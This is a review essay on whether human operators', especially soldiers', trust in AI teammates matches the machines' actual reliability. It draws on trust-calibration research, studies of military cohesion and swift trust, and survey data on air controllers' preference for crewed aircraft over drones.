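# Whether operators' trust in AI teammates tracks the machines' actual reliability

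## What trust, reliance and reliability mean, and how to compare them

Research on trust in automation is part of human factors, the applied psychology of people working with machines. It covers how people decide whether to depend on a system that acts or advises on their behalf, and what goes wrong when they depend on it too much or too little. The field took shape in the 1980s, when interest in computer-based decision aids surged. Early studies found that users followed these aids even when the advice was clearly wrong, as Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues recount in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023). Other researchers traced accidents partly to operators who did not believe the information from their control systems.

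The US Department of Defense wants intelligent machines to serve as trusted partners as well as tools, according to Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) in *Trusted Partners*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They found few US military research programmes on autonomy or AI that directly study trust in human-machine teams. Soldiers learn whom to trust through shared danger, time together and reputation. The same processes may shape their trust in machine teammates, and may push it above or below what the machine's performance warrants. Testing this requires a measure of trust, a measure of performance and a rule for comparing the two.

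An operator is a person who directs or supervises a machine, or acts on its output, and who can accept or reject that output. An AI teammate is a machine that people present or treat as a team member. It has a role in a shared task and some freedom to act or advise.

### Trust, reliance and reliability

A lot of later work takes its definition of trust from Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review that joined research on trust between people to research on machines. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Both conditions matter, because an operator who is certain of the outcome has no need for trust, and one who loses nothing by a failure can claim to trust the agent without risk. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues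 (2020) criticize much laboratory work on these grounds, arguing that experimenters learn nothing about trust by simply asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task.

Reliance is what the operator does, such as handing over a task, following advice or leaving the machine unchecked. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the machine shape trust, which is an attitude. Trust then shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and the intention leads to the act. But an operator may trust an automatic system and not have time to engage it, or decide that engaging it is not worth the effort. Workload and the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand also affect reliance. Trust and reliance can therefore diverge, as they have among military aviators in simulators. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system improved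 users' sense of how reliable it was but hardly affected their willingness to take its advice.

Reliability is how often the machine does its task correctly under stated conditions. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, built a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes and set it to be right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad. An operator would need to know the weather to judge how far to trust the drone.

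Researchers measure trust with questionnaires, with behaviour such as taking the machine's advice, or with bodily signals such as brain activity. Counting how often people follow advice measures reliance, which Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, openly use as a stand-in for trust because they see no definite way to measure the inner attitude. A study may also lack a measure of reliability. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* had no measurement of the system's performance, so it asked users to judge whether their own trust matched that performance, and they may have judged wrongly.

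### What it means for trust to track reliability

Lee and See use "calibration" for the correspondence between a person's trust in a machine and the machine's capabilities. But the claim that trust tracks reliability could mean any of three things.

The claim may be that operators' ratings of trust rise when the machine improves and fall when it gets worse. Even when ratings move in the right direction, it can be hard to judge whether the level of trust is right, because a score of 5 out of 7 and a success rate of 80% are in different units. Ratings can also move too little. If the drone's reliability fell from 90% to 50% and the average rating fell only from 5.5 to 5, Lee and See would call this poor resolution, meaning that a large range of capability maps onto a small range of trust.

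The claim may instead be about use, meaning that operators hand over more work to a more reliable machine. The share of work handed over and the machine's reliability are both percentages, so the comparison looks exact.

The most demanding claim is that operators can tell right output from wrong, case by case. This ability is called discrimination, and it is different from use. Suppose a machine is right in 80 of 100 cases. Operator A accepts 80 of its answers at random. Operator B also accepts 80, but picks them with some skill, so only 4 are wrong.

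| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Cases judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 68 |
| Operator B | 76 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 92 |
| Someone who accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

Two operators can each accept 80% of the output of a machine that is right 80% of the time, so their overall rate of use matches its reliability. But Operator A accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, while Operator B accepts 95% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Operator A would do better by accepting everything. A rate of use that equals the machine's success rate is therefore a poor target and poor evidence of judgement.

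The literature uses "calibration" both for a match between levels of trust and reliability and for the ability to tell, case by case, whether the AI is right. Henrique and Santos call a person perfectly calibrated only if they have this second ability, and by that standard Operator A is badly calibrated. Using "calibration" only for the match in levels and giving the case-by-case ability its own name is clearer.

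Discrimination is hard to measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI and eight how often they switched to its answer, but neither figure shows whether the advice was correct. Even counting how often people accepted correct advice can mislead, because they may have reached the same answer alone. Twenty of the experiments therefore had people answer first, see the advice, and then answer again. Discrimination is clearest when a person drops a wrong answer for correct advice or keeps a right answer against wrong advice, and these cases can't be identified without the person's first answer. Twenty of the 22 experiments tested novices, which limits what the review can show about soldiers.

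Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) quantify the distinction in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They count reliance only over cases where the machine's recommendation differs from the operator's own. Let R be the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both recommendations, and B the real operator's expected score. Let Rm be the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who must follow the machine exactly as often as the operator does. R − Rm is the loss from following the machine too often or too seldom, and Rm − B is the loss from following it in the wrong cases. They express both losses as shares of the gain that ideal teamwork would bring over the better of human and machine alone. If all 100 cases in the example are disagreements, Operators A and B have the same Rm, and the entire gap of 24 cases between them is a loss of discrimination.

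A team's average performance alone can mislead about whether trust was too high or too low. Guo and colleagues point to experiments in which the team beat the human alone but lost to the machine alone. That result suggests too little reliance, but most of the loss came from people accepting wrong recommendations, which the usual definition counts as too much reliance. Operator A fits both descriptions, because A accepted 16 wrong answers but would have gained 12 cases by accepting everything.

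### Over-trust, under-trust and automation bias

Over-trust is more trust than the machine's reliability warrants, and under-trust is less. As an example of over-trust, Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. As an example of under-trust, they cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

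*Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022), a conference presentation on pilots and software that flies dogfights, gives a stricter test, borrowed from Okamura and Yamada, that includes the operator's own skill. Operators over-trust a machine when they expect it to perform better than they would but it actually performs worse. They under-trust it when they expect it to perform worse than they would but it actually performs better. Suppose an operator would be right 75% of the time by hand and believes the pothole drone is right 90% of the time. If the drone is right only 50% of the time in bad weather, every inspection the operator hands over lowers the chance of a correct result by 25 percentage points. If the same operator expects the drone to be right 60% of the time when it is actually right 90% of the time, every inspection done by hand lowers that chance by 15 points.

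On this test, a mistaken belief counts only if it leads to the wrong choice. An operator who expects a 95% success rate from a machine that succeeds 90% of the time has overrated it, but should still use it if their own success rate without it is 75%.

In Okamura and Yamada's original version, people choose by comparing the machine with what they *think* they can do themselves, a detail the slides leave out. For example, an operator might correctly estimate that the machine is right 90% of the time, but believe their own rate is 95% when it is really 75%. This operator will refuse the machine, and an observer who infers trust from use will record under-trust, although the operator judged the machine correctly and overestimated only their own ability.

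Automation bias is the behaviour of following wrong machine output, or of missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, describe how it can result from over-trust, when an operator overrates a tool and lets its recommendation replace vigilance and analysis. Automation bias and over-trust do not always occur together. Operator B follows four wrong answers in a hundred while using the machine rather well, so a single bad decision after a wrong output is weak evidence that the operator's general level of trust was too high.

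### Warranted trust

Trust can also match reliability by luck. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, restate a requirement from Jacovi and colleagues that trust is warranted only when the machine's trustworthiness causes it. One can test this by imagining a change in the machine's ability to do its job and asking whether the user's trust would change too.

Jacovi and colleagues give the example of people who trust an AI model because its interface is polished. These people will often be right, because well-funded projects tend to produce both good models and good interfaces. But if someone degraded the model and left the interface alone, their trust would stay the same, so it is unwarranted even while the model works well. Similarly, suppose a squad expects its robot to succeed nine times in ten because the robot has been through a firefight with them,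 and it does succeed that often. Then a software fault cuts the rate to six in ten. If the squad sees the failures and still expects nine in ten, its earlier accuracy was a coincidence. Researchers can detect this only by varying the robot's reliability and measuring whether trust changes, because a single comparison of trust with reliability cannot reveal it.

Benk and Sokol object more broadly to the idea of calibration because, they argue, it presupposes a known right answer and a stable standard, and many real decisions have neither. They imagine a hiker who asks an AI tool for the faster of two paths, gets the shorter one, and is hurt in a storm because that path has no shelter. The tool was right about distance, but calibrated trust in it did not make the choice a good one. The objection seems sound, and it limits what researchers can measure. They can score a machine on whether an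 image shows a tank, but there is often no right answer for whether a commander should act on the image.

### Why operators need other people's word

When failures are rare, judging a machine's reliability by watching it takes far more watching than most people can manage. If a machine fails with probability p on each independent run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n faultless trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero.

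After thirty runs without a failure, a machine's failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. A machine that fails once in twenty runs has about one chance in five of completing thirty without a failure, and one that fails once in a hundred has about three chances in four. Lowering the upper limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. These figures assume that the runs are independent and cover the conditions that matter to the operator, so thirty runs on the same dry road are little evidence of how the machine will perform in mud.

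Personal experience can also leave out kinds of failure that an operator has never met. Lebiere and colleagues built a computer model of how people learn to rely on an automated search aid that was right 70% of the time. The model stored each encounter as a memory and gave more weight to recent and frequent ones. Its estimate of the aid's reliability was close to the ratings that people gave. If operators do learn this way, failures they have never met have no direct weight in their expectations. Poor reliance habits can also persist. Okamura and Yamada note that people recalibrate only in response to new evidence, and they may get none until they change what they are doing. For example, an operator who never uses the machine has no chance to see it succeed.

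Operators draw on what others tell them about a machine. Lebiere and colleagues list training and conversations with other users, alongside direct feedback, as sources of well-calibrated trust. Mehrotra and colleagues summarise a 2008 experiment with a combat-identification aid, in which participants who knew how reliable the aid was trusted it more and relied on it more than participants who did not know.

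Second-hand trust of this kind can be warranted. Jacovi and colleagues accept both a track record and an expert's opinion as proper grounds for it, provided the evaluation behind them would detect a machine that could not do the job. A test report meets this requirement if the testers ran the machine in the relevant conditions. A story that circulates in a unit meets it only if people would tell the story differently if the machine got worse. Lee and See observe that reputation, gossip and formal roles shape people's trust in others they have never met; we trust engineers, for example, because of the training and regulation behind the title. They found some evidence that the same holds for machines, but very little research on the question.

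## How soldiers come to trust one another

Soldiers find it hard to judge one another's reliability, much as operators do with machines, because few see a comrade under fire often enough before their own lives depend on that person. In 1870 the French officer Ardant du Picq wrote that four brave strangers would not dare attack a lion, but four less brave men who knew each other well would, because they were "sure of their reliability and consequently of mutual aid". His remark opens *Why They Fight* (2003), by Wong, Kolditz and colleagues, a US Army War College study of soldiers in the invasion of Iraq.

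Most later research on the subject concerns cohesion, the bonds that hold a unit together, and why soldiers keep fighting when they could run or surrender. Researchers treat trust as part of the explanation and have usually inferred it from the reasons soldiers gave. Their findings can therefore suggest how trust forms, but are less useful for judging how accurate it is.

### Shared danger and time together

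Many German soldiers kept fighting in the last months of the Second World War, when Germany had plainly lost. Shils and Janowitz (1948), in *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II*, used interviews with German prisoners to explain why. They attributed this to the primary group, the small circle of men in the company with whom a soldier lived and fought. As Wong and colleagues summarise the argument, the group met a soldier's bodily needs, gave him affection and esteem, and made him feel powerful. He worried less about saving himself while it did so, and surrendered more easily once the group broke up.

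Shils and Janowitz judged that Nazi convictions sustained the German army's tenacity "only to a very slight extent", as quoted by the historian Stephen Fritz in Library of Social Science's *Great Authors on World War II* (2016). Fritz also notes that another historian, Omer Bartov, objects that ordinary German soldiers carried firm ideological beliefs into the war, especially in Russia. Critics add that primary groups rarely had a chance to form on that front because men died too quickly. If so, something other than personal bonds kept those units fighting.

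For *The American Soldier* (1949), the sociologist Samuel Stouffer and his team asked American combat veterans what had mattered most in making them want to keep going. The most common answer was to get the war over and go home, and ties to the group came second. Dinter, a writer on soldiers' behaviour in battle, gives figures that fit this ranking, with almost 40% wanting to finish the job and 14% mentioning the small group. Armies have repeated the finding about group ties ever since, though 14% is a modest share. On more specific questions, such as those about pride in the unit, 80% of answers showed strong attachment. The measured importance of group ties seems to depend a good deal on how researchers worded the question.

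Roger Little, a sociologist who spent several months with a rifle company in Korea, thought "buddy relations" were critical to survival. His *A Study of the Relationship Between Collective Solidarity and Combat Role Performance* (1955) examined how membership of such groups was related to what men did in combat. Charles Moskos, another sociologist, interviewed soldiers in Vietnam and suggested that men formed close bonds out of self-interest, because they wanted to stay alive. On this reading, shared danger can support trust without any affection, because each soldier needs the others alive and alert and knows that they need the same. Neither study separates the effect of danger from that of time spent together, because the men experienced both.

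Wong and colleagues asked Stouffer's question of soldiers and marines in Iraq, most of whom had just spent about three weeks in continuous contact with the enemy. In more than 40 interviews, the most common answer was that they fought for their buddies. The researchers concluded that these bonds made soldiers feel responsible for the others' safety and let them stop worrying about their own. For example, a driver could watch the road because he believed someone else was watching everything behind him.

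The soldiers said that such bonds took weeks and months to form, through joint training and also through boredom. One described sitting in the dirt about 18 inches from the same man for a month, until they had talked about their families and everything that was wrong at home. Others described learning who was bad-tempered in the morning and what annoyed each person.

More than a dozen journalists who had travelled with US Army units also gave accounts, which are useful because the journalists began as outsiders. One recalled that the soldiers were suspicious at first but accepted him as he shared their dangers and hardships. Another came under sniper and artillery fire with the lieutenant assigned to look after him, then camped in the desert for about a week, where the two often talked for hours. He thought the attack had helped form the bond, but he couldn't tell what the talking had contributed.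 Soldiers can also grow attached to people who add nothing to the unit's fighting strength. One company left a reporter's and a photographer's cots in place after they went home and let nobody else sleep there.

The researchers found the opposite among Iraqi prisoners of war, whom they interviewed in a camp at Umm Qasr. These men felt little for their squads, and what loyalty they had was to soldiers of their own tribe or region. They said they had fought because they feared punishment by the ruling Baath Party, and they surrendered without much concern for the men beside them. Weak cohesion could explain the surrenders, but so could the same units' poor training, their distant officers or, in one platoon, a strength of nine men out of an authorised 48.

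### Affection or commitment to the task

A soldier might trust a comrade who cares about him, or one who wants the job done and knows how to do it. In a 1993 RAND report, Robert MacCoun distinguished social cohesion, which is friendship and emotional closeness, from task cohesion, which is a shared commitment to a goal that needs everyone's effort. He argued that task cohesion is associated with good performance and that social cohesion has little to do with it. Friendship can even do harm, for example when members of a close group stop disagreeing with one another or attack their own officers. Wong and colleagues cite a count of nearly 800 such attacks on officers in Vietnam.

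The Iraq study favored friendship as the explanation for why soldiers fight. The dispute that followed mattered for policy, because the US then excluded openly gay people from the military on the ground that they would damage cohesion. In 2006 MacCoun, Elizabeth Kier and Aaron Belkin published a rebuttal (described in Palm Center, 2006). They argued that a large body of research on military and civilian groups had found no independent effect of social cohesion on performance. They also objected that the Iraq study gave no evidence that the soldiers it quoted were typical. The Army War College side replied that the critics had misunderstood the study, which was about why soldiers fight and did not try to measure how well they fight.

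That reply describes the interviews fairly, but the study's claims went beyond them. According to the Palm Center, the study linked the army's early success in Iraq to social cohesion and called the US Army the best in the world because of "an unmatched level of trust" among its soldiers. Interviews about motives cannot support a claim about success. The critics had good evidence that liking one's comrades does not by itself make a unit effective, but that evidence does not show whether soldiers need to like a comrade to trust him.

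*The Word of Command*, a 2006 article by the sociologist Anthony King, started a related debate by attributing cohesion largely to communication and drill. King argued that soldiers hold together because they have practised the same routines until each knows what the others will do. Guy Siebold, a research psychologist who had worked for the US Army, replied that bonds of trust between members are the core of cohesion and that King had left out too much about them. *Combat, Cohesion, and Controversy* continued the debate after King expanded his case into a book, *The Combat Soldier*. In *Broadening the perspective on military cohesion*, King (2021) notes that the wars after 2001 gave scholars a vast amount of new evidence on small units, and they still disagree about what it shows.

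A machine can carry out a drill without caring about anyone, so if King is right, soldiers could come to trust it as a teammate. But if the soldiers in Iraq described their own trust accurately, a machine could perform every drill perfectly and still lack the care that their trust depended on.

### Trust without a shared past

Many people have to start working with strangers immediately. In *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups*, Meyerson, Weick and colleagues (1996) used the term "swift trust" for the trust that forms in groups that come together for one job and then dissolve. The members have no time to gather evidence about one another, so they rely on whatever information they have.

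Soldiers come to trust one another mostly by sorting people into categories. A soldier who needs a wound dressed trusts the medic because she is a medic. *Swift trust theory*, an encyclopedia article, explains that the group acts as if trust were already there and finds out as it goes whether it was right to. It adds that hurried people may also sort by tone of voice or style of dress. Miles (2016), in *Trust Development and Performance in Self-Managed Teams*, describes these cues as proxies for a person's ability, integrity and benevolence. A proxy is useful only to the extent that it tracks what it stands for. A medic's badge is informative because the army trains medics and fails some of them.

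Robert and colleagues (2009), in *Individual Swift Trust and Knowledge-Based Trust*, treat swift trust and the trust that grows from experience as distinct, with different causes. They therefore measured swift trust before team members knew anything about how the others behaved. Without that early measurement, a researcher who finds high trust after a month cannot tell whether it developed during the month or was there on the first day.

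The main military evidence for swift trust comes from Israel. *Cohesion during military operations*, by Ben-Shalom, Lehrer and Ben-Ari, reports observations of combat units during the al-Aqsa Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000. Commanders were assembling forces from different arms of the military for short operations. The soldiers often had no common background, so under the classic theory they should have fought badly. The researchers judged that their fighting power had not suffered and proposed swift trust as an important part of the explanation, along with several other factors.

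This is good evidence that a unit can function without long acquaintance, but weaker evidence that swift trust is the reason, because the observers had no comparison group without such trust. Israeli forces were also much better armed than their opponents, so the improvised units may not have faced fighting hard enough to reveal weak trust. And the soldiers were not complete strangers, since they belonged to the same military and could assume a good deal about one another's training.

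Ukraine is a harder case. Daniel Smith, a captain in the Swedish Armed Forces, spent three months there between May and September 2023 interviewing soldiers and officers who had been in combat, many of whom had recently been civilians. Swedish Defence University's *Field studies in Ukraine provide insights about cohesion in military units* (2023) reports his interest in how to build cohesion "when there is no standing unit that continuously trains together". His doctoral thesis, *Focalizing Warfighters*, followed in 2025.

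Smith concluded that cohesion in combat is temporary, according to the Swedish Defence University's *Why soldiers stick together in battle*. It depends on how soldiers see themselves, how they see their leader at that moment, and a common understanding of combat from training in many realistic scenarios. He found that soldiers fought mainly to preserve who they were, including their relationships and plans for the future, and secondarily out of loyalty to the group. He therefore thinks armies are wrong to break down recruits' civilian identities. His findings contradict the Iraq interviews on motive but fit the Israeli study rather well on cohesion, which in both cases came and went with the task. But his research, like the Iraq interviews, consists of soldiers' own accounts, and people do not always know why they did something.

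### Trust in leaders

Competence has a clearer role in research on leaders. When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, Patrick Sweeney was an army officer halfway through a doctorate in social psychology. General David Petraeus asked him to interrupt his studies to help with the opening operations, and Sweeney quickly designed a study of trust to carry out among soldiers in combat, as Wake Forest University's *Patrick Sweeney research featured in 'The 3 C's of Trust'* recounts.

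*Trust and Influence in Combat* (Sweeney, Thompson and Blanton, 2009) reports two studies, one in combat and one that repeated it outside combat, testing a model of how leaders earn trust and how that trust gives them influence. In the model, leaders earn trust by creating cooperative interdependence, in which they and their soldiers need each other to reach a common goal, and by coming across as credible, which takes both competence and good character. The studies tested the model with structural equation modelling, a statistical method that checks whether a whole set of proposed links fits the data at once. After some modification, the model fitted in both settings.

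Soldiers in combat judged leaders partly by their competence. They would presumably have put less trust in a highly competent officer whom they thought dishonest. The two kinds of evidence also fit what Moskos suggested about shared danger, because leaders who depend on their soldiers have a reason to use their competence on the soldiers' behalf.

Trust in a leader also changes with time. Dirks, Sweeney and Dimotakis (2021) point out that two new leaders can be equally trusted after several months even though trust in one has risen and trust in the other has fallen. Only such changes can show whether soldiers are learning from what they see, and a single survey would miss them.

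### Whether soldiers' trust tracks competence

Sweeney and colleagues showed that soldiers tend to trust people they see as credible. To show that trust tracks actual competence, a study would have to compare it with a measure that did not come from the same soldiers, such as marksmanship scores or an outside assessor's rating. Otherwise, soldiers might rate a leader as competent because they already trust the leader. *Keeping up Spirits*, a survey of 1,413 Dutch soldiers in Afghanistan in 2009 and 2010, has a similar limit. It examined how trust in leaders affected morale, but the soldiers reported both, and neither measures how well the leaders led.

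Soldiers' accounts of trust in Iraq give some reason for doubt. Wong and colleagues write that the soldiers' confidence was "not simply trusting in the competence, training, or commitment" of a comrade. It was trust in someone closer than a friend who wanted to look after them. One man said he had relied on a comrade named Taylor to keep watch while he drove. He said Taylor had always done so, and he took the fact that they were both still there as proof.

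Survival is weak evidence that a partner is reliable. By the rule of three, which surgeons use to estimate the risk of complications that have not yet occurred, 21 days without a lapse are still compatible with a partner who lapses on about one day in seven. Taylor may also have missed threats that came to nothing. And a driver whose lookout failed him badly might not have lived to be interviewed, so a researcher who talks to survivors will hear mostly about comrades who deserved their trust or were lucky.

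Stouffer's team came closer to an independent test by using an outcome that the soldiers did not report themselves. They recorded companies' attitudes before the Normandy landings and later compared them with non-battle casualties, many of them psychological. Within a regiment, the companies with the worst attitudes had over 50% more of these casualties than companies with better attitudes. But the team measured general attitudes, and soldiers in a company with fewer breakdowns do not necessarily judge each other well.

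The same surveys show that soldiers' attitudes can contradict the facts. According to EBSCO's overview of the research, members of the air force were unhappy with their chances of promotion although these were very high, while military police were content with much lower chances. Both groups compared themselves with the people around them. If trust works in the same way, a soldier in an excellent squad may distrust a comrade who is merely good, while a soldier in a poor squad may trust a less capable one.

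Soldiers' trust in one another probably reflects competence to some extent, since they see each other train and a gross failure is hard to hide. Nobody has shown how closely it does, so it is hard to say whether trust in machines falls short of that standard.

### What the cues tell a soldier about a person, and about a machine

The cues soldiers use to judge one another are reasonable, even if nobody has measured how well they work. One cue is shared danger. Suppose a sentry spots 95% of attackers if he stays alert and 60% if he dozes off. If he has nothing at stake and an even chance of staying alert, his expected detection rate is 77.5%. If fear for his own life raises that chance to 90%, the rate rises to 91.5%. His comrades can therefore trust him more because he is in the same trench, even if they know nothing else about him. They can infer from the shared danger that he is more likely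 to make an effort, but not that he has good eyesight.

A motion sensor that detects 90% of attackers does so whether or not the attackers would destroy it too. An operator who trusts it less because it has nothing to lose is correcting for carelessness, a weakness it does not have. A first prediction is therefore that *operators will trust a machine less when it does not share their danger, even if it is as reliable as an alternative that does.* This would lead to under-trust whenever the machine is good enough to be worth using.

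A person may operate the machine from a distance, and that person's effort may well depend on what is at stake. Distance can also worsen performance, for example by narrowing the view or delaying the signal, in which case lower trust may be correct. A fair test therefore has to hold reliability constant, or at least measure it. Ground controllers who direct both crewed and remotely piloted aircraft could provide such a test. If their distrust of the remotely piloted aircraft disappeared once they saw equal success rates, lack of information would explain it better than lack of shared danger.

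Soldiers learn whom to trust by spending time together because people's habits persist. Someone who checks a rifle carefully every evening will probably check the radio too, and a month in a fighting hole gives others many chances to notice. Conversation also helps, since a person who talks honestly about trouble at home may also admit to a mistake on patrol. A machine's performance on one task may not predict its performance on another. A robot that climbs stairs perfectly may fail on wet grass, and a software update can change its behavior while its name and appearance stay the same. Designers choose how a machine sounds, so a pleasant voice is little evidence that it is reliable.

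After six months with a robot, a squad may have named it and feel that they know it thoroughly, even though they have seen too few runs to rule out a serious failure rate. So the second prediction is that *familiarity may make soldiers like a machine more without teaching them when it will fail.* This would lead them to trust an unreliable machine too much, but would do little harm if the machine were reliable.

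Operators who see the outcome of each run and can connect failures with their causes may learn a great deal about a machine, including limits that no manual mentions. Researchers can test this by asking operators before each run whether the machine will succeed. Forecasts that improve over the months would show that familiarity has taught the operators something. They might instead grow fonder of the machine without getting better at predicting its failures, as might happen among soldiers with a long-serving ground robot.

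Finally, reputation also gives a soldier a reason to be reliable, since a bad name loses him good postings and perhaps the company of the others. A machine has no such incentive. Its manufacturer does, but a lost contract may come years after the failure, and complaints from a unit in the field can seldom bring one about.

Reputation could work better for machines than for soldiers in one respect, because the army can pool the records of identical machines. If 300 copies of a robot each make one run and three fail, the army can estimate the failure rate at 1%, which no single squad could have done in months. But somebody has to count the successes. People talking over a meal pass on the three failures and leave out the 297 uneventful runs. They would tell the same three stories about a robot that failed three times in 30 runs, a rate ten times as high.

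The third prediction is therefore that *a machine's reputation may be based on stories of vivid events rather than on how often the machine succeeds or fails.* This could make trust either too high or too low. A story about a robot that drove into a ditch should lower trust, and one about a machine that saved somebody's life should raise it. Accounts of rescues by the F-16's automatic ground-collision system might raise trust in this way.

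Swift trust relies on categories, which makes it harder to apply to a machine at the first meeting. "Medic" is a narrow category, and medics have to pass an examination. "Robot" and "AI" cover machines that have almost nothing in common, so an operator who has used a bad one may distrust a good one, or the reverse. A commander who introduces a machine as a member of the team also creates expectations about loyalty and effort that no one has tested. A certificate that stated the task, the conditions and the failure rate would be closer to what the medic's badge provides.

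## Air controllers and remotely piloted aircraft

A joint terminal attack controller directs air strikes close to friendly ground troops. The aircraft may have a pilot aboard or be a drone flown by a pilot in another country. Both pilots are human, but only the one aboard can die if the enemy hits the aircraft. If shared danger builds trust, as soldiers' accounts suggest, controllers should prefer the onboard pilot even when the remote one is equally good.

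### What the controllers preferred

Macdonald and Schneider questioned about 450 US personnel from all the services between 2014 and early 2015, and reported on them in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (2018). Some were controllers, who have the authority to call in strikes for a ground commander. Others were joint fires observers, who give controllers targeting information. The journal Security Studies later published the research as *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies*.

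Schneider and Macdonald recruited respondents for *Views from the Ground on the A-10 Debate* (2016) by touring bases from Camp Pendleton to Fort Bragg and contacting veterans' groups and social media sites for controllers. They asked each person to choose between a crewed and an uncrewed aircraft in imagined scenarios that put the aircrew, the ground troops, the mission or civilians at risk. In one scenario, the enemy had surface-to-air missiles. Another was "danger close", meaning that the strike would land near enough to friendly troops to put them at significant risk of injury.

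Almost 90% of respondents preferred a crewed aircraft when the enemy was nearby and the risk of friendly fire was high, according to the researchers' 2017 Foreign Affairs article, *Why Troops Don't Trust Drones*. The figure was 63% when both the aircrew and the ground troops faced high risk.

Macdonald and Schneider distinguish confidence, the belief that an uncrewed aircraft can complete a mission effectively, from trust, the willingness to use one for it. A controller might believe that a drone can hit a machine gun 50 metres away and still not want to use it for the strike. Neither confidence nor this willingness is quite the attitude that Lee and See call trust. In their terms, confidence is a belief about the machine, and the willingness to use it is close to an intention to rely on it. Macdonald and Schneider hoped to find out how much confidence it takes to produce trust but could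 not, and they suggest that controllers' confidence in drones may still have been too low.

The respondents' choices measure only which aircraft they prefer. Someone who prefers a crewed aircraft may still be perfectly willing to use a drone if one is overhead. The title of the Foreign Affairs article therefore makes a stronger claim than the 90% figure supports.

### Skin in the game

In the interviews, controllers talked much less about weapons than about wanting a "warm fuzzy", or feeling of reassurance. Schneider and Macdonald write that controllers wanted a pilot with "skin in the game", who flew low enough to be in danger too. MPR News' *Op-ed pick* (2014) excerpts an op-ed in which two writers who had come to value drone teams express the same feeling, recalling of the crews that "we never once prayed that they be brave".

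A pilot in danger may try harder, or may show commitment to the troops by turning up. One controller told the researchers that pilots who are afraid won't come, and that those who think they can do it will do everything they can to help. Askonas and Howard (2018), in *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*, draw the opposite lesson from this remark. They point out that a remote pilot can ignore the danger to the aircraft and come anyway. Howard had directed both crewed and remotely piloted aircraft as a controller in Iraq.

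Controllers could trust crewed aircraft more than drones even if drones helped troops more often. Suppose crewed aircraft answer 80 of 100 dangerous calls and succeed in 90% of those, while drones answer all 100 and succeed in 80%. The crewed aircraft help the troops 72 times and the drones 80 times. A controller who remembers only the aircraft that arrived will rate the crewed ones higher, although requesting a drone would have been the better choice.

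Pilots also shared rather little of the danger to ground troops. Askonas and Howard note that insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan had not shot down any fixed-wing aircraft on close air support, the job of attacking enemies near friendly troops. The danger pilots did face was different from the troops' danger. If a bomb misses an enemy machine gun, the soldiers below may die while the pilot flies home.

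The preference for crewed aircraft was weaker when the aircrew was at high risk along with the troops (63%) than in the friendly-fire scenarios (almost 90%). If shared danger were the main reason for the preference, one might expect it to be strongest there. The drop does not refute that explanation, because controllers may have been reluctant to get a pilot killed. But it does show that danger to the pilot can count against a crewed aircraft as well as for it.

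Respondents also named particular aircraft more than 100 times, unprompted. The A-10, a slow attack aircraft used mainly for close air support (CAS), received 48% of these entries. The AC-130, which also specialises in CAS, received 13%, the F-16 fighter 9% and the F-15 1%. All four have a pilot aboard, so a pilot's presence cannot explain the differences. A-10 pilots fly low, which fits the skin-in-the-game explanation, but the A-10 also has a bigger gun, can stay overhead longer, and has pilots who specialise in helping ground troops. One controller wanted someone "trained just for CAS" and said that the person in the seat mattered more than the aircraft. That is closer to what MacCoun called task cohesion, which a remote pilot could also offer.

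The researchers came closest to isolating the effect of the pilot's presence when they asked interviewees to choose between one crewed A-10 and ten remotely piloted ones. The controllers chose the single crewed aircraft. Their choice is hard to explain only by the chance of hitting the target. If the crewed A-10 succeeded 90% of the time, ten remote ones acting independently would do better as long as each succeeded more than about 21% of the time. But ten aircraft have more chances to hit the wrong people, and a jammed signal might disable all of them at once. Askonas and Howard think the question mostly measured affection for the A-10. They compare it to asking a cavalryman in 1913 whether he wanted ten horseless carriages or one horse.

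### Experience with drones and their crews

Askonas and Howard suspected that many respondents distrusted drones because they had hardly worked with them. Few armed drones were available outside special operations before about 2010, and the Marine Corps still had none of its own when Askonas and Howard wrote.

In Macdonald and Schneider's data, respondents who had served in Iraq or Afghanistan did not differ significantly in their preferences from those who had not, and neither did those who had controlled an armed drone in combat. On average, 20% of the missions that respondents had controlled involved drones. Respondents above this average were slightly more favourable to drones, but a difference at least this large would appear about 31% of the time if experience made no difference (p = .308).

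Contact with the crews had a larger apparent effect. Controllers reported having met the crew face to face beforehand 12% of the time with crewed aircraft and 6% with drones. They had spoken by phone 30% of the time with crewed aircraft and 13% with drones. Among respondents who had above-average contact with drone crews, the share preferring drones doubled, as did the share with no preference. The p-value was .1146, still above the conventional threshold of .05.

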